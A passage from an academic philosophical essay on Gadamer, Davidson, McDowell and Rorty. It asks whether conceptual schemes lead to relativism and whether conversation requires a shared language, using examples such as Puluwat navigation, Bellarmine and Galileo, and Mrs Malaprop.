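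McDowell's reply, "Gadamer and Davidson on Understanding and Relativism", depends on the idea of a *sideways-on* picture of thought, which he had already used in *Mind and World*. When two people on a cliff look out to sea, someone further along the path can see the people, the sea, and the direction in which they are looking. McDowell thinks philosophers are tempted to picture human thought as a whole in this way, with a system of concepts inside a boundary, the world outside it, and themselves off to one side where they can see both.

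Nobody can stand outside all concepts, because to say what lay beyond the boundary we would have to use the concepts that are supposed to be inside it. Friedman's description of two systems, each with its own world, requires us to look at both from the side. We can look at two people on a cliff that way because we are somewhere else on the same path, but if we cannot make sense of looking at one system from the side, we cannot do it for two.

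McDowell accepts that another person's thinking can be opaque at first and may take work to understand. He thinks this work brings us to stand beside her, where we can join her in "directing a shared attention at the world". He denies that it consists in filling in the missing links between an outline of her mind and an outline of the world.

The sailor David Lewis studied with Caroline Islands navigators around 1970. He drew lines on paper, as on a chart, to show where an island out of sight from the canoe must lie. The drawing baffled one expert navigator, who never viewed the sea from above. The navigator made sense of it by imagining that he was sailing two voyages at once, in opposite directions, and then agreed that Lewis had put the island in the right place. The two men reasoned very differently, but about the position of the same island.

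McDowell wrote in 1994 that even before we understand a stranger, "the world she engages with is surely already within our view". Friedman asked how this could be so if we cannot yet think the stranger's thoughts. McDowell can answer that having the world in view does not mean having every fact in view. Before Lewis learned any navigation from the islanders, he could see the canoe, the swell and the stars, but not that a certain star's position meant the voyage was a third over. The claim that the conceptual is unbounded means only that all such facts are thinkable by people who have the concepts or could learn them, not that anyone must already have them all.

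Some things do escape a newcomer more completely, because they exist only through a people's customs. A visitor may see a man pour some of his drink on the ground and have no idea that he is greeting his dead grandfather. Much of life consists of such things, including marriages, debts and insults, so it is natural to speak of "the world of the Puluwat islanders". McDowell does not object to this way of speaking, but he says it does not prevent us from adding that "there is one world". If two islanders are married by the custom of the island, that is as true for the visitor as for their parents.

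Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes supports McDowell here, because Friedman's phrase about conceptual systems that constitute worlds closely resembles the picture Davidson rejected, in which schemes impose order on the world. McDowell can set aside Davidson's questionable claim that we cannot understand truth apart from translation, because he needs only the more modest result that we have no good reason to believe in a space of reasons that outsiders could never enter. In Gadamer's terms, a horizon is always open to fusion with another.

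Davidson wrote that without schemes we regain "unmediated" touch with familiar objects, but in McDowell's account a language and a tradition seem to come between us and the objects. McDowell says that Davidson meant to exclude things like sense data, inner items that we are supposedly aware of first and use to learn about the world at second hand, and a language is not an item of that kind. A trained navigator who sees a tern flying past at dusk knows that land lies in that direction, because terns go home to roost. His teachers made it possible for him to see this, but he sees the bird directly, without first being aware of some inner item.

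The reply is convincing about relativism, but it does less to settle the charge of idealism, which arises even if there is only one tradition. McDowell answers by distinguishing the act of thinking from what a person thinks. Thinking that terns nest on a certain Pacific island requires a thinker, but the fact that they nest there does not, and they would have nested there even if nobody had ever sailed the Pacific. The distinction is sensible, but someone who already suspects that the world depends on thought will ask what entitles McDowell to it. He offers no theory in reply, and thinks philosophers feel the need for one only because they begin from the sideways-on picture.

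### Gadamer on views of the world

McDowell relied on a few pages near the end of *Truth and Method*, where Gadamer discusses languages as views of the world. Gadamer first grants the premise of Friedman's objection, that people from different linguistic and cultural traditions see the world differently and that the "worlds" of past ages differ from one another and from ours. He then argues that this does not make the world itself relative.

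Gadamer denies that our views of the world fall short of some correct view that a being outside all human languages might have. He thinks no position outside all human languages exists, so the comparison makes no sense. But he does not conclude that there are only views. Nobody doubts, he says, that the world can exist without human beings, and perhaps one day it will. Everyone who has a view of the world takes it to be a view of that world.

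Gadamer uses an idea from Husserl about perception to explain how the two points fit together. If you see a table from the door and then from the window, neither view shows you the whole table, and the table has no appearance apart from those it has from different places. Yet each time, you see the table itself. Lynch observes that many philosophers who accept that we understand only an aspect of things conclude that reality itself is out of reach. Gadamer's comparison is meant to show why we need not conclude this.

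Gadamer then points out that a person who speaks one language can come to understand how the world looks to the speakers of another without leaving the first, whereas you cannot have the view from the door while you are standing at the window. He writes that "each worldview can be extended into every other". He compares people who learn a foreign language to travellers who return home with new experiences, and contrasts them with a water animal that becomes a land animal and has to live in a different way.

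Gadamer's example of two views in a single language is the sunset. We know that the Earth turns, but we still say that the sun sets. He defends the phrase because it describes what anyone standing on the ground sees. The Puluwat navigator's moving islands are similar. A sailor can learn the method without forgetting his charts, just as a railway passenger can see the platform slide away without believing that the station is moving.

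These passages support McDowell's reading, though they do not prove as much as Gadamer says. The fact that people have learned many foreign languages is good evidence that no known human tradition is closed to outsiders. It is weaker evidence that *every* possible view of the world can be extended into every other. Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They would be an exception, since they could not take in our view, although we could take in theirs.

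Gadamer is less careful about natural science. He says that scientists' idea of what exists "in itself" is relative to a particular way of knowing and willing, one directed at control. He has some good reasons to think that physics does not give us the whole truth. Even an equation that covered everything, including the observer, would need a physicist to do the calculating, and physics does not tell us whether a treaty is fair. But if the findings of physics held only for people who want to control nature, that would be relativism about truth, and Gadamer's reasons don't support that conclusion. Harbour engineers study the tides because they want to bring ships in safely, but the moon also causes tides on coasts where nobody has built a harbour. His remarks are defensible if they mean that scientists choose their questions for certain purposes and leave other questions unasked.

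### Relativism and self-refutation

A much quicker reply to relativism goes back to Plato. Suppose someone says that all truth is relative to a tradition. If they mean this is true for everyone, they have admitted a truth that is not relative. If they mean it is true only in their own tradition, people outside that tradition have no reason to accept it. Critics have used the same argument against people who say, as Gadamer does, that history conditions all human thought, on the grounds that such people seem to exempt their own claim from historical conditioning.

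In the middle part of *Truth and Method*, Gadamer agrees that relativism refutes itself in this way, but asks what the argument achieves. Heidegger had complained that people use such arguments to catch their opponents by surprise. The person who uses one wins the exchange without learning anything about how history affects thinking, and usually without convincing the relativist. Gadamer compares this to a trick argument in Plato's *Meno*, that nobody can look for anything, because we have no need to look for what we know and would not recognise what we do not know. The flaw is hard to identify at once, yet people find things out every day. Socrates answers with a story about the soul's earlier lives, and then gets a slave boy to work out a geometry problem.

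Gadamer returns to the subject in the pages that McDowell uses, where he says that the argument is "out of place" against his own position. He is right that knowing history has conditioned us does not give us an unconditional standpoint. He adds that we are dealing here with "life relationships" and not with judgements that have to be free of contradiction. That defence is weak, because his claim that history conditions all human thought is a judgement.

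Gadamer does not need the defence, because the self-refutation argument works against the view that truth is relative, and his statement concerns where our thoughts come from. A woman can say without contradiction that everybody's opinions depend on their upbringing, and admit that she believes this because she grew up among sociologists. What she says may still be true. Gadamer comes close to this answer in "Hermeneutics and Historicism", where he allows that people may one day stop believing that history conditions thought, but denies that this would show the belief to be contradictory.

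### Does openness bring agreement?

Friedman could accept McDowell's remark that our worldview is receptive to correction and still ask whether traditions open to correction will come to agree. If they might not, a relativist about justification can fall back on the claim that each tradition will always have its own good reasons.

The dispute over the Earth's motion is a useful test, since people on both sides were open to correction. Several passages of Scripture, including the story of Joshua, seemed to contradict Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a 1615 letter, Cardinal Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, wrote that if anyone truly demonstrated that the Earth moves, it would be better to say that we do not understand these passages than to call the demonstrated thing false. But he doubted that such a demonstration existed.

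Jesuit astronomers in Rome had already shown the same readiness to learn. In 1611 they checked what Galileo had seen through his telescope and confirmed that Venus has phases like the Moon's. These phases were incompatible with Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets, which they later gave up. Many of them then adopted the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. It predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's system. The Church did not allow books that presented the Earth's motion as a fact to be printed in Rome until 1822.

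The two sides therefore came to agree about Venus because they were open to correction, but they went on disagreeing about the Earth for two centuries. Bellarmine was willing to give up his reading of Scripture if the Earth's motion were proved, but without a proof he gave Scripture more weight on questions of astronomy than Galileo did. A tradition can be open to correction and still have its own standard for how much evidence is enough. McDowell's reply doesn't rule out that two traditions could keep learning from each other and never agree.

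That is a real limit, but it does not bring back Friedman's many worlds. The Earth moved for both the theologians and the astronomers while they disagreed. Agreement would not have settled whether it moved either. In 1633 the Inquisition made Galileo declare that he no longer believed in the Earth's motion, so everyone in the room briefly professed the same false opinion.

Larrauri Pertierra argues that Gadamer's logic of question and answer leaves it uncertain how anyone could tell that a conversation between traditions had led to progress, and that this uncertainty risks a form of relativism. The criticism has some force, because Gadamer prefers to say that we understand differently and is wary of saying that we understand better. It matters most where nobody can point to evidence like the phases of Venus, for instance when people from two traditions disagree about what children owe their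 parents.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* contains a partial answer. A tradition falls into what he calls an epistemological crisis when its members can no longer solve their problems by their own standards. If they find that a rival tradition can solve these problems and explain why their own methods were bound to fail, they have reason, by their own standards, to think the rival superior. MacIntyre's account shows that one tradition can rationally defeat another without a neutral judge, and it gives a sense to "better" that Gadamer's account lacks. But a tradition may never reach such a crisis, and its members may not admit it if it does.

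### Rorty's ethnocentrism

Kristin Gjesdal, in *Gadamer and Davidson on Plato's Dialectical Ethics* (2014), describes Richard Rorty and McDowell as turning to Gadamer to get past what they see as limitations in Davidson's theory. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty attacked the idea that the mind is a mirror whose accuracy philosophers should inspect. According to Midtgarden, he drew on Gadamer to present his own project as "post-epistemological", and he used Davidson's criticism of the third dogma of empiricism, the division between conceptual scheme and raw content. Rorty concluded, though McDowell resisted this, that without the division there is nothing to inspect, and only the conversation in which people justify their beliefs to one another remains.

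In the same book, Rorty asks whether we can call Cardinal Bellarmine illogical or unscientific for citing Scripture on the structure of the heavens. He thinks we can do so only by standards that later generations worked out, partly as a result of Galileo's victory. He does not infer that Bellarmine was right in his own world. We are the heirs of Galileo's side, he says, and we should go on calling it the right one. But Rorty exaggerates the gap between Bellarmine and Galileo. Bellarmine's letter shows that he already accepted one relevant standard, since he agreed that a demonstration in astronomy would overrule his reading of Joshua.

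In "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985), Rorty separates three views that people call relativism. One is that every belief is as good as every other, which he thinks refutes itself. Another is that "true" has as many meanings as there are ways of justifying beliefs, which he thinks eccentric. The third, which he holds, is that there is nothing to say about truth or rationality apart from describing the ways of justifying beliefs that a given society, *ours*, uses. He calls this ethnocentrism. A relativist says that all traditions are equal, but would have to stand outside them to know this. Rorty thinks we have to start from where we are, and that we can't defend doing so without arguing in a circle.

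Rorty and McDowell agree up to this point, since both reject the view from the side. Rorty also uses Davidson against the idea of closed cultures. He says that cultures have no axioms and that nothing prevents a member of one from gradually taking up the beliefs of another. He thinks people wrongly imagine cultures as rival geometries, which cannot be reconciled because mathematicians built them from contradictory axioms.

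Rorty holds that we owe justification only to other people, while McDowell holds that in talking to other people we are also trying to get the world right. Suppose that all the navigators of an island agree that land lies two days to the north, and it does not. Everyone they could consult would approve of their belief, but they will still find open sea if they sail there. Rorty can say that the belief was justified but not true, since he accepts what he calls the cautionary use of "true", which reminds us that a better-informed audience may one day disagree. But a better-informed audience here is one that knows more about where the land is. It is hard to see how Rorty can explain "better" without mentioning the land, as his view requires.

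Gadamer is closer to McDowell here, because he thinks that understanding is always directed at a subject matter. Rorty (2000) instead takes Gadamer's sentence "Being that can be understood is language" to mean that we only ever understand things under descriptions, and that no description is closest to how they are in themselves. On this reading, we understand something better when we have more to say about it and can connect it with more of what people have already said. Rorty's reading captures what Gadamer says about views of the world that extend into one another, but it leaves out his statement that everyone who has such a view takes it to be a view of a world that could exist without us.

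Bjørn Ramberg reads Davidson partly through Rorty's book, as Midtgarden explains, and takes from him a view one could call semantic historicism. On this view, what words mean depends on the changing history of how people use and interpret them. Gadamer gives the example of the German word *Tugend* ("virtue"), which people nearly always used ironically by his time. A modern reader who finds it in an eighteenth-century sermon may smile, though the preacher used it seriously.

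In his 1989 book on Davidson, Ramberg used this idea to reinterpret incommensurability as a temporary breakdown in communication, which happens when speakers keep relying on conventions that no longer work between them. They get over it by going back to interpreting each other. On this account, a difference between traditions is a breakdown of this kind, and we need not suppose that the speakers live in separate worlds. Historicism about meaning does not lead to relativism about truth either, any more than your friend's odd use of "yawl" did. We need the history of *Tugend* to find out what the preacher was claiming, but that history does not determine whether he was right.

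## Does conversation need a common language?

Ramberg thinks speakers can get over a breakdown in communication by dropping their conventions and interpreting each other. If so, perhaps they never needed the conventions. Davidson drew this conclusion, and it is the one point on which he openly disagreed with Gadamer.

In "Gadamer and Plato's *Philebus*", his 1997 essay on Gadamer's first book, Davidson agreed that people understand one another by talking, that they must already have a world in common before they can talk, and that language fully exists only when they use it with each other. But he denied that a conversation presupposes a common language, or even requires one. In his view, we can never assume that other people mean by their words what we mean by ours, so understanding always involves translation, even between neighbours. What people create in a dialogue, he wrote, is "not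 a common language but understanding". He added that he might disagree only because he had not fully understood Gadamer, and several of Davidson's readers think he had not.

### What Davidson made of the Plato book

Kristin Gjesdal, in her chapter of Machamer and Wolters's collection, traces the misunderstanding to Davidson's view that Gadamer's 1931 book explains how objective thought is possible. On this reading, two people with different opinions about the same thing test them against each other, and so learn to distinguish what either of them thinks from how the thing is. Davidson praised this account but thought Gadamer could have strengthened it by noticing that Socrates changes his mind in the *Philebus*. In Plato's early dialogues, the other speaker always turns out to hold inconsistent opinions and Socrates never does, so it is hard to believe that Socrates learns anything from the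 discussion.

Gjesdal replies that, for Gadamer, it does not matter whether Socrates changes his mind, so long as the people he questions discover something about how they live. In the *Laches*, for example, Socrates asks two Athenian generals what courage is, and neither can tell him. They find that they cannot explain what they have demanded of their soldiers and themselves for years. Gadamer wrote that Socrates' questions lead back to the person who answers them, even when they begin with some specialised subject. Gjesdal calls the result self-transformation and argues that it remained Gadamer's main concern in *Truth and Method*, where the great texts of the past have the role that Socrates has in the dialogues.

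She quotes a sentence from *Truth and Method* that describes people who reach an understanding as "transformed into a communion in which we do not remain what we were". It is on the same page as the claim about a common language that Davidson rejected, which suggests that the two are connected. Gadamer seems to mean a common language that people reach by changing, whereas Davidson was thinking of a vocabulary and grammar that they bring to the conversation.

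### Mrs Malaprop's epitaphs

Davidson had already argued that people need no such vocabulary and grammar in common. His 1986 essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* takes its title from Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals*, in which Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Audiences laugh at the mistake but understand her, and Davidson asks what they have to know to do so.

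The usual answer is that speaker and hearer share a system. Davidson divides this answer into three principles:

1. Meaning is *systematic*. What a sentence means depends in a regular way on its words and their arrangement, so people can understand sentences they have never heard.
2. Meaning is *shared*. Speaker and hearer have the same method of interpreting the speaker's words.
3. Meaning is *prepared*. They learned this method before the conversation began, and it consists of conventions.

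Davidson calls literal meaning "first meaning" because a hearer has to grasp it before grasping anything else the speaker is trying to do. When Diogenes asked Alexander the Great to stand out of his sunlight, he wanted Alexander to move, and Davidson adds that Diogenes also wanted to leave posterity a good anecdote. Diogenes could achieve either aim only if Alexander first understood that he was being asked to stand out of the light.

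Suppose you hear Mrs Malaprop boast of "a nice derangement of epitaphs". Your *prior theory* is how you are prepared to interpret her, given your knowledge of English and what you can tell from her age, dress and manner. According to this theory, she means that some inscriptions on tombstones are in pleasant disorder. That would be an odd boast, and "epitaphs" sounds like "epithets", so you revise your theory while she is still talking. Your *passing theory* is how you do interpret her on this occasion. Mrs Malaprop's prior theory is her idea of how you are prepared to interpret her, and her passing theory is the one she intends you to use.

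A speaker can also do this deliberately. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" and tells Alice that "glory" means a nice knockdown argument, because his words mean whatever he chooses. The philosopher Keith Donnellan, whom a critic had accused of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory, replied that if he ended his answer with "There's glory for you", his readers would know exactly what he meant. Davidson agrees with Donnellan and thinks that Humpty Dumpty failed:

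| Speaker | How the speaker expects the hearer to be prepared | How the hearer is prepared | How the hearer ends up taking the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Malaprop | to hear about an arrangement of epithets | to hear about a derangement of epitaphs | as about an arrangement of epithets |
| Donnellan | to hear about glory | to hear about glory | as about a knockdown argument |
| Humpty Dumpty | to hear about glory | to hear about glory | Alice does not know what he means |

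Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice cannot guess what he means. Davidson concludes that Humpty Dumpty cannot mean what he says he means, since people cannot intend to do something in a way they know will fail. Speakers can therefore give words new meanings only if they can reasonably expect the hearer to understand.

In the two successful cases, speaker and hearer share a passing theory, but neither learned it beforehand and they may never use it again. They did learn their prior theories beforehand, but Mrs Malaprop's differed from yours. Most philosophers and linguists have thought of a language as something that speakers both share and learn in advance, and Davidson finds nothing in the exchange that fits this description. He concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is what they supposed it to be. Passing theories satisfy the first two principles but not the third.

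Davidson argues that even if you and Mrs Malaprop share a general framework, such as the rules of English grammar, you cannot work out what she means by "epitaphs" from that framework alone. He also doubts that speakers share even that much. The linguist James McCawley had reported experiments in which a researcher named Haber gave people made-up words and a task that forced them to use the plurals. Speakers of apparently the same dialect turned out to have different rules for forming these plurals. Other linguists dispute this, and Davidson says his argument does not depend on it.

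Davidson's argument shows that shared conventions are not enough for understanding, because anyone who relied on them alone would have misunderstood Mrs Malaprop. It gives weaker support to the claim that we can do without them. You could work out her meaning because you knew the words "epithet" and "epitaph", and because she used "nice", "a" and "of" as you do. Silvana Ballnat argues in *The Problem of Sharing Language* (2014) that you hit on "epithets" because your expectations had already excluded such things as a stressful vacation or a shooting at the cemetery. Davidson admits that what people learned earlier is essential to arriving at a passing theory.

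Lepore and Ludwig report that Davidson later held that knowledge of a shared language is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. The example of Mrs Malaprop supports only the claim that it is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, Davidson needs speakers who begin with no words in common.

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher who thought of language as a social practice, objected that the argument would also destroy Davidson's own project. If there are no languages, it is hard to see what a theory of truth for a language would describe. Davidson can answer that it describes how one person speaks at one time. He insists that even a passing theory for a single remark has to be complete. Once "epitaph" means epithet, it takes on all the logical connections of "epithet", so if Mrs Malaprop has arranged her epitaphs, it follows that she has arranged some words. *Systematic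 Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* argues that Davidson still retained too much, because nicknames and slips of the tongue undermine the idea that a systematic theory can account for meaning. They do seem to undermine it as an account of how hearers think, and Davidson himself says that we reach passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", without rules. But a systematic theory may still correctly describe what a hearer ends up understanding.

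### Shared objects

Davidson holds that speakers need to have the objects around them in common. In another essay he imagines two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate without help. The best the speaker can do is consistently apply a few distinguishable sounds to things he thinks his companion can also see. He need not use his native language, because his companion will learn nothing from the fact that other people elsewhere make the same sounds.

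Gjesdal quotes an example from Davidson in which a speaker says "Sta korg" whenever something red is in plain sight. Suppose he says it of a cart, an apple and a scarf. His interpreter notices that the remarks are alike and that the things prompting them are alike, and concludes that "Sta korg" is about red things. In this triangulation, one line runs from the speaker to the cart, another from the interpreter to the cart, and a third connects the two people as they respond to each other.

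Davidson thinks the interpreter helps determine what the man's words are about. Whenever the man says "Sta korg", light reaches his eyes and something happens in his brain, so the light and the brain events cause his words as regularly as the carts and apples do. If we consider him alone, we have no particular reason to say he is talking about carts and not about light. But the interpreter reacts to the cart too. On this view, the words are about the cart because it is the cause that their reactions have in common.

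Triangulation also lets the two of them apply the idea of a mistake. If the man says "Sta korg" of a brown cow at sunset and the interpreter sees that the cow is brown, one of them may be wrong. Briscoe (2007) explains in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World* that, according to Davidson, a creature can distinguish how things are from how it takes them to be only if it communicates with at least one other, and a creature that cannot draw this distinction has no thoughts. Davidson holds that thought without communication is impossible in principle. This is a different kind of claim from the psychological finding that babies begin to follow an adult's gaze reliably at about nine to twelve months, or the undisputed point that this helps them learn to talk.

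Briscoe rejects that stronger claim because a person who reasons alone already needs the distinction. A hermit who believes his axe is in the shed, and then finds the shed empty, learns that he was wrong without anyone disagreeing with him. Davidson could reply that the hermit must once have talked to other people, but that assumes what Briscoe questions. The case against a common language holds whether or not Briscoe is right, because it requires only that two people *can* settle what they are talking about by responding to the same things. If they can, they don't need to work out a language before agreeing about the object. Davidson thinks they do both together, in a single process of "triangulating the world".

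Ramberg, whom Midtgarden quotes, notes that Gadamer and Davidson both think only agents who interact in a common world can understand each other. They differ about what it is to have a world in common. According to Lynch (2013), in *Answering to the World*, Davidson's objects affect our beliefs only as causes, whereas Gadamer thinks the world consists of meaningful states of affairs that can give us reasons. Gjesdal similarly says that we encounter things as a hammer, a table or a poem, not as bare objects that we label afterwards. If you show a poem to a man who has never seen writing, you share an object in the sense that triangulation requires, because you are both looking at the same marks on the same paper, but you do not yet share a poem.

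### What Gadamer means by a common language

In the sentence Davidson objected to, Gadamer writes that every conversation presupposes a common language, then adds that it is better to say that a conversation creates one. This correction would make little sense if he meant German or English, which existed before any conversation now taking place in them.

Gadamer rejects the idea that language is a tool for labelling things or passing on thoughts we already have. He traces this idea to Plato's *Cratylus*, in which the speakers debate whether names are correct by nature or by convention. Ballnat, discussing this view, admits that language often feels like a tool, because we can choose one word over another. But when she asks for an ice cream after a hard day, she is thinking about the ice cream, not the words "ice cream". Gadamer calls this the self-forgetfulness of language, meaning that we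 normally overlook the language we are speaking because our attention is on what we are talking about.

Gadamer also adapts an idea from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a German scholar of the early nineteenth century, who held that every language carries a view of the world. For Gadamer, people have a world to talk about only because they have language, and a language exists only in presenting that world, not as an empty form that they fill with experiences. Sharing a language in this sense means seeing a subject in the same terms.

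Suppose two sisters are discussing whether their father can go on living alone. One talks about his safety and the other about his independence. They both speak English, and each knows what the other's words mean. After an hour they notice that they are both worried that he never asks for help, and from then on they discuss how to make asking easier for him. Neither could have put the matter this way at the start. Gadamer would say that the conversation has created a common language. Davidson would say that the sisters understood each other's words all along and have now come to agree about their father.

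### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute may therefore be verbal. Vessey (2012), in *Gadamer and Davidson on Language and Thought*, argues that Davidson's objections do not apply to Gadamer's view because Gadamer uses "conversation" as a technical term. Davidson's examples include ordering a crate of lemons and directing a taxi driver, which people can do without seeing anything in a new way. Gadamer means an exchange, like the sisters' hour, in which the partners try to reach an understanding about a subject and allow their views to change.

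Vessey thinks the difference in usage comes from a deeper one about language and thought. The deeper difference may lie in how much the choice of words matters. It cannot be that Davidson believes in thoughts without language, since he denies that creatures without speech can think. For Davidson, if I can say in my way what you say in yours, nothing important depends on which way we use. For Gadamer, searching for the right words is part of finding out what we think, so the sisters' new description of the problem is also a new understanding of it.

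Lynch (2014), in *Does Conversation Need Shared Language?*, traces the disagreement between Davidson and Gadamer to different views of what counts as *one* language. Davidson was used to arguing with philosophers who identify a language by its rules of grammar and meaning, and he assumed Gadamer did the same. On Lynch's reading, Gadamer distinguishes languages by subtle differences in the concepts they express, which change as people apply them to new cases. When judges decide that a bicycle is a carriage, they slightly alter the concept of a carriage for everyone who follows their decision. A lawyer and a cyclist may therefore follow the same grammar without quite sharing a language.

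Differences of this kind also exist between languages in the ordinary sense, such as German and English. The philosopher Christopher Gauker gives the example of a German who says that praying before meals is a certain family's *Gewohnheit*. The word can mean a habit or a custom, and English speakers have to judge from what the family does which one is meant.

Lynch focuses on conversations between people who do not share the same concepts, and he argues that these are a problem for Davidson's principle of charity. For example, a small girl tells her grandmother that her uncle is generous because he gave her an enormous toy bear. The grandmother knows that the uncle is rich and forgot the girl's last three birthdays. If she interprets the girl's claim so that it is true, she will take "generous" to mean something like "giving large presents", and the two of them will not disagree. But then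 the grandmother cannot teach the girl anything about generosity, because the girl was never talking about it.

Charity does not require the grandmother to take this line, since it allows her to attribute mistakes that she can explain. But the choice between a different meaning and a false belief is awkward here, because the girl has some grasp of generosity and is still learning what it is. Davidson deliberately leaves such cases out of his essay on malapropisms. He assumes that his interpreter already has a mature set of concepts, and says that learning a word for a concept we do not yet have is a "far deeper and more interesting phenomenon" than learning a new word for an old one. Lynch's objection therefore concerns something Davidson chose not to explain. This limits what Mrs Malaprop's case can show, since she has the concept of an epithet and merely uses the wrong word for it.

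Ballnat thinks Gadamer and Davidson both reject the idea of language as a finished set of rules, but that they differ because for Gadamer language also carries a tradition. A person who learns to speak takes over expectations about what is important and what is worth asking, and uses them in every later conversation. Ballnat suggests that Davidson's prior theories should include such expectations. She also distinguishes two senses of "common language" in Gadamer: the minimum of interaction that people need before they can talk at all, and the more developed form that they work out by talking.

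This explains how Gadamer can say both that conversation presupposes a common language and that it creates one. But Ballnat adds that, since having a world and having a language are the same thing for Gadamer, it makes no difference whether we say speakers share a world or a language. If so, Gadamer and Davidson have nothing left to disagree about, and the reconciliation seems too easy. Davidson's two strangers share a world as soon as they can both see the same cart, long before they share any expectations about what is worth asking.

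Robert Dostal, the editor of the *Cambridge Companion to Gadamer*, thinks the conflict is real, and on Ballnat's account he traces it to Gadamer's and Davidson's different understandings of language. He also thinks one of their basic agreements is that there is no gap between the world and our schemes or views of it, so he does not think the conflict makes Gadamer a relativist. Lee Braver, by contrast, believes that Davidson misread Gadamer's terms and that both philosophers were trying to explain how people understand each other without a common language.

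Vandenabeele (2012), in *Why Share a Language or Tradition?*, thinks Davidson is right that communication does not need a common language but underestimates how far it depends on tradition. He also warns that Gadamer's openness may remain theoretical and leave people's actual circumstances unchanged. This assessment seems roughly right if "common language" means a common vocabulary and grammar, which Gadamer was not defending. Dostal is right that a difference remains, because Davidson never included the way a subject shows itself to people in his account of what their words mean.

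### I, thou and we

In the essay that answers Friedman's charge of relativism, McDowell also defends the importance of a shared language against Davidson. Radical interpretation begins with two people who can already think and talk, and McDowell asks how anyone acquires these abilities. He answers, as in *Mind and World*, that children learn to think by learning a language that other people already speak. Someone raised this way can go on to understand strangers who speak differently, but this ability depends on having once shared a language.

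Davidson thinks that a shared way of speaking is enormously convenient but not necessary for understanding. In a passage that Briscoe quotes, Davidson sees no reason in theory why people who understand each other need ever "to speak, or to have spoken, as anyone else speaks". A toddler who calls water "wawa" may make herself understood for months before she says "water". Davidson can say that understanding comes before similar speech here, while McDowell can say that the mother hears "wawa" as an attempt at "water" and answers it as part of a practice she already belongs to.

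McDowell connects his defence with a contrast the philosopher Robert Brandom draws between two ways language might be social. On an "I–we" account, we measure each speaker against the community as a whole. Brandom objects that this makes the community the final judge, so it can never be wrong. He prefers an "I–thou" account, on which language consists of relations between individuals who each track what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Wanderer, in *An I without a You?*, argues that Brandom implicitly treats saying "I" as independent of being able to address anyone as "you", and that Brandom's own project gives him reasons not to.

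Davidson's view is also of the I–thou kind, because his triangles contain two people and no community. McDowell agrees with Brandom that a community cannot make its opinions true, but he denies that a shared language must have that power. His "we" is the practice that lets one person recognise another as a speaker, and two people who share it may both find that everyone around them is mistaken.

Recognition of this kind does not divide people neatly into those who share a language and those who do not, which is a difficulty for McDowell. The traditional dialects spoken between Amsterdam and Vienna change gradually, so each village understands the next, but a farmer from one end could not follow a farmer from the other. Davidson suggests that people share a language to the degree that they tend to arrive at the same passing theories. McDowell can accept that languages have no sharp borders,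 since he needs only the claim that every speaker grew up sharing a practice with *somebody*. But this claim does not imply that any two people in conversation must share a language with each other. A Dutch farmer and an Austrian farmer may each have learned to think from their neighbours, and then understand each other by pointing at the things they mean.

An unusual case also casts doubt on the claim about upbringing. When a school for deaf children opened in Managua, Nicaragua, in 1977, most of the pupils had only gestures they had made up with their own families. Their teachers tried, with little success, to teach them Spanish by lip-reading. Among themselves the children combined their gestures, and younger pupils who arrived later turned the result into a sign language with its own grammar. As Davidson would predict, the first pupils communicated before any common language existed among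 them. But what they could say to one another grew along with the language they were making, which fits Gadamer's sentence quite well, provided we keep the correction in it.

### A shipload of pirates

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, gives a different reason for thinking that languages are essentially shared. He compares Davidson's speakers to a shipload of pirates who each have a personal language, one resembling English, another Chinese and another Arabic. On Davidson's view, the pirates could communicate perfectly well so long as each had a theory of what the others' sentences meant. Gauker thinks this is untenable because the meaning of a person's words depends on what other members of the community mean by them.

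He relies on arguments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other speakers of English could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A customer who orders a beech hedge without knowing what a beech looks like has still ordered beeches, and can complain if the nursery delivers something else.

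Davidson can account for the hedge example, because the customer intends the nursery to take "beech" in the gardeners' sense. This makes his meaning depend on other people, but they need not speak as he does. He might rely entirely on a Polish gardener who calls the tree *buk*. Pirates could also divide their labour across languages if an English-speaking captain asked for whatever the Chinese-speaking cook considers safe to eat. So Gauker's example shows that meaning is often social, which is more than Davidson liked to admit, but it does not show that the people involved must share a language.

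Gauker also complains that Davidson makes all communication into interpretation. If a tourist asks Gauker the way to St Peter's church, he tells her to go to the end of the street and turn left at the crucifix. Neither stops to consider what the other means, and Gauker finds it absurd to suppose that both are constantly applying a theory of meaning. Davidson replies that the theory only describes what a competent hearer can do, and that hearers need not know any such theory or have one working in their brains. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it also means that the theory does not explain what happens when the tourist follows the directions, which is what Gauker wants to explain. He suggests that much of it depends on mental images, such as those a person uses to see how the parts of a tap fit together.

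According to Gauker, we talk about meaning mainly when ordinary exchanges run into difficulty. Suppose someone tells you that a friend who denied being in love was "dissembling", and you do not know the word. The speaker explains that to dissemble is to hide one's feelings without quite lying. Gauker regards this explanation as a proposal to use the word that way, which past usage supports but does not require. If you accept it, you both commit to a way of talking that you did not share before. Gauker does not mention Gadamer, but this is close to what the two sisters did when they stopped arguing about safety and independence.

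## What must people already agree on, and how much difference can they then understand?

If someone tells you that to dissemble is to hide your feelings without quite lying, you can learn the word because you already know what feelings and lies are. Gadamer and Davidson both think that people can come to agree about one thing only if they agree about a good deal else. Lazurca argues that for Davidson the agreement that matters comes about during conversation, while for Gadamer some of it must exist beforehand. Lazurca concludes, surprisingly, that the theory that demands more agreement lets us understand people who are less like us.

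### Before the conversation and during it

Davidson requires speaker and hearer to agree about what the speaker's words mean, but this agreement need last no longer than the remark. When Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs", for example, her hearer only has to understand that she means "epithets" on that occasion.

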